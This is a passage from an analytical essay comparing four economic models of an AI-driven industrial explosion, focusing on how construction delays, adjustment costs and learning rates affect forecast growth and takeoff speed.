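Construction delays weaken the effect of learning even without a floor, and they weaken it most when growth is fastest. Binder's delay formula implies that a 1% fall in the cost of capital raises growth by 1 / (1 + gτ) per cent, where g is the growth rate and τ is the delay in years. With a three-month delay, a 1% fall in cost raises growth by 0.85% when the economy doubles every year, 0.59% when it doubles every three months, and 0.32% when it doubles every month.

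GATE's adjustment costs have a similar effect. For ordinary capital, total spending rises roughly with the square of the expansion rate when growth is fast. Making machines ten times cheaper therefore allows growth only about three times as fast, which in effect halves the learning exponent b. The default adjustment costs for chips rise more steeply and divide the exponent by four. At b = 1/3, cumulative output would then have to double 12 times for learning to double the growth rate of computing power, if that growth is already fast.

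The table applies each of these corrections separately and gives the number of years needed for a 1,000-fold expansion. In every case, the starting doubling time is one year, including the effect of the delay or adjustment cost. The delay column assumes that machines begin work three months after factories commit the resources for them, and its figures are approximate.

| Learning exponent b | Formula alone | Floor at half of today's cost | Three-month delay | Adjustment cost for ordinary capital |
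|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 1/3 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The delay and the adjustment cost produce almost the same results. They describe overlapping problems, so adding both to a forecast would count some of the friction twice. In all three corrected columns, learning still shortens the expansion by at least a third. Whether costs fall at all matters at least as much as how quickly they fall, since moving from no learning to b = 0.2 saves about four years and moving from b = 0.2 to b = 1 saves between one and four more.

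All of this assumes that the delay stays the same. If better methods make construction faster as well as cheaper, growth stays closer to the formula. Binder already assumes that AI-run construction sites work around the clock and finish in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories today. He also lists limits that better management can't remove, including the time that concrete takes to set and chip factories take to reach full yield.

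### The four models on one scale

The models forecast different things, so their results are hard to compare directly. One test is to halve the cost of hardware instantly in each model and measure the change in its main output. Another is to vary the cost assumption across the range the modellers consider plausible and compare the effect with that of changing a different parameter. The figures for the Full Takeoff Model and GATE come from simplified calculations with the published equations and settings, because neither project has published results of these tests from its full simulation.

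| Model | Effect of halving hardware cost | Effect of varying the cost assumption | A more influential or comparable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Cheaper chips shorten a 2.7-year takeoff by about three months | Hardware return from 4.3 to 7.1: takeoff goes from 2.8 to 2.5 years | Extra compute needed for full automation, 10 to 100 million times: takeoff goes from 0.8 to 6.2 years |
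| GATE | Cheaper machinery and buildings raise growth in ordinary capital from 22% to 45% a year | Hardware return from 4.3 to 7.1: chips improve 19-fold or 20-fold in ten years | Timescale for expanding chip capacity, 1 to 4 years: price of doubling computing power in a year goes from 3.75 to 39 times normal |
| Forethought | Growth doubles | b from 0.2 to 1: 1,000-fold expansion goes from 5.4 to 1.4 years | Starting doubling time, 1 to 3 years: 1,000-fold expansion takes three times as long |
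| Binder | Cheaper robots and chips raise growth from 79% to about 82% a year | Robots and chips from free to ten times the central cost: doubling time goes from 0.8 to 1.5 years | Factory hours, from today's to every hour of the week: doubling time goes from 1.2 to 0.55 years |

Forethought's result is the only one of the four that depends mainly on the learning rate, which is the parameter with the weakest evidence. Growth in the Full Takeoff Model depends more on spending and software, and GATE's hardware return takes decades to have a noticeable effect. Binder assumes that only a small part of the economy's capital gets cheaper. If all of it did, his model would be as sensitive to the learning rate as Forethought's.

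These comparisons depend on the range chosen for each parameter. The tenfold range for robot costs is wide, and the range of 4.3 to 7.1 for the hardware return is narrow. The most important exception is a 1,000-fold rise in computing costs, which Binder concedes would slow growth. If the pattern in his tables held for an increase that large, and computing made up about a quarter of the combined cost of robots and chips, the economy would take roughly 20 years to double. If chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, offsetting the increase would take 25 years. Offsetting it faster would require most of the improvement to come from better software.

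Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a much fuller published sensitivity analysis than Forethought's industrial explosion model, which tests only the steepness of the experience curve, in three cases. Binder's paper varies factory hours, robot costs, mining, construction delays and reinvestment, and finds that no single one of them dominates. A two-year delay before buildings become useful cuts growth from 79% to 49% a year. Raising the capital needed for all mining and drilling tenfold cuts it to 32%. With the other costs and delays already included, reinvesting less cuts it from 59% to 32%.

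Part 2 of the series reaches a similar result for the transition from today's economy. At today's factory hours, electricity output takes 4.1 years to double if robots and chips are free and 4.3 years at the central cost. Running factories round the clock cuts the doubling time to 2.4 years.

The amount of money invested at the start has little effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simple version of the transition, investors use part of each year's output to build a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The whole economy doubles in about five years if they devote 13% of output to this sector, and in about twelve if they devote 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector's growth compounds. Halving that sector's cost of capital would roughly halve either doubling time.

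Forecasts that compare two countries are more sensitive to learning than forecasts for a single country. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and with fixed technology the ratio stays at four. If b = 1/3 and the leader keeps what it learns to itself, it is 6.4 times as large as its rival when the rival starts and 16 times as large a year later. If the rival can copy the cheaper methods, it starts out growing faster than the leader did, and the gap widens much less.
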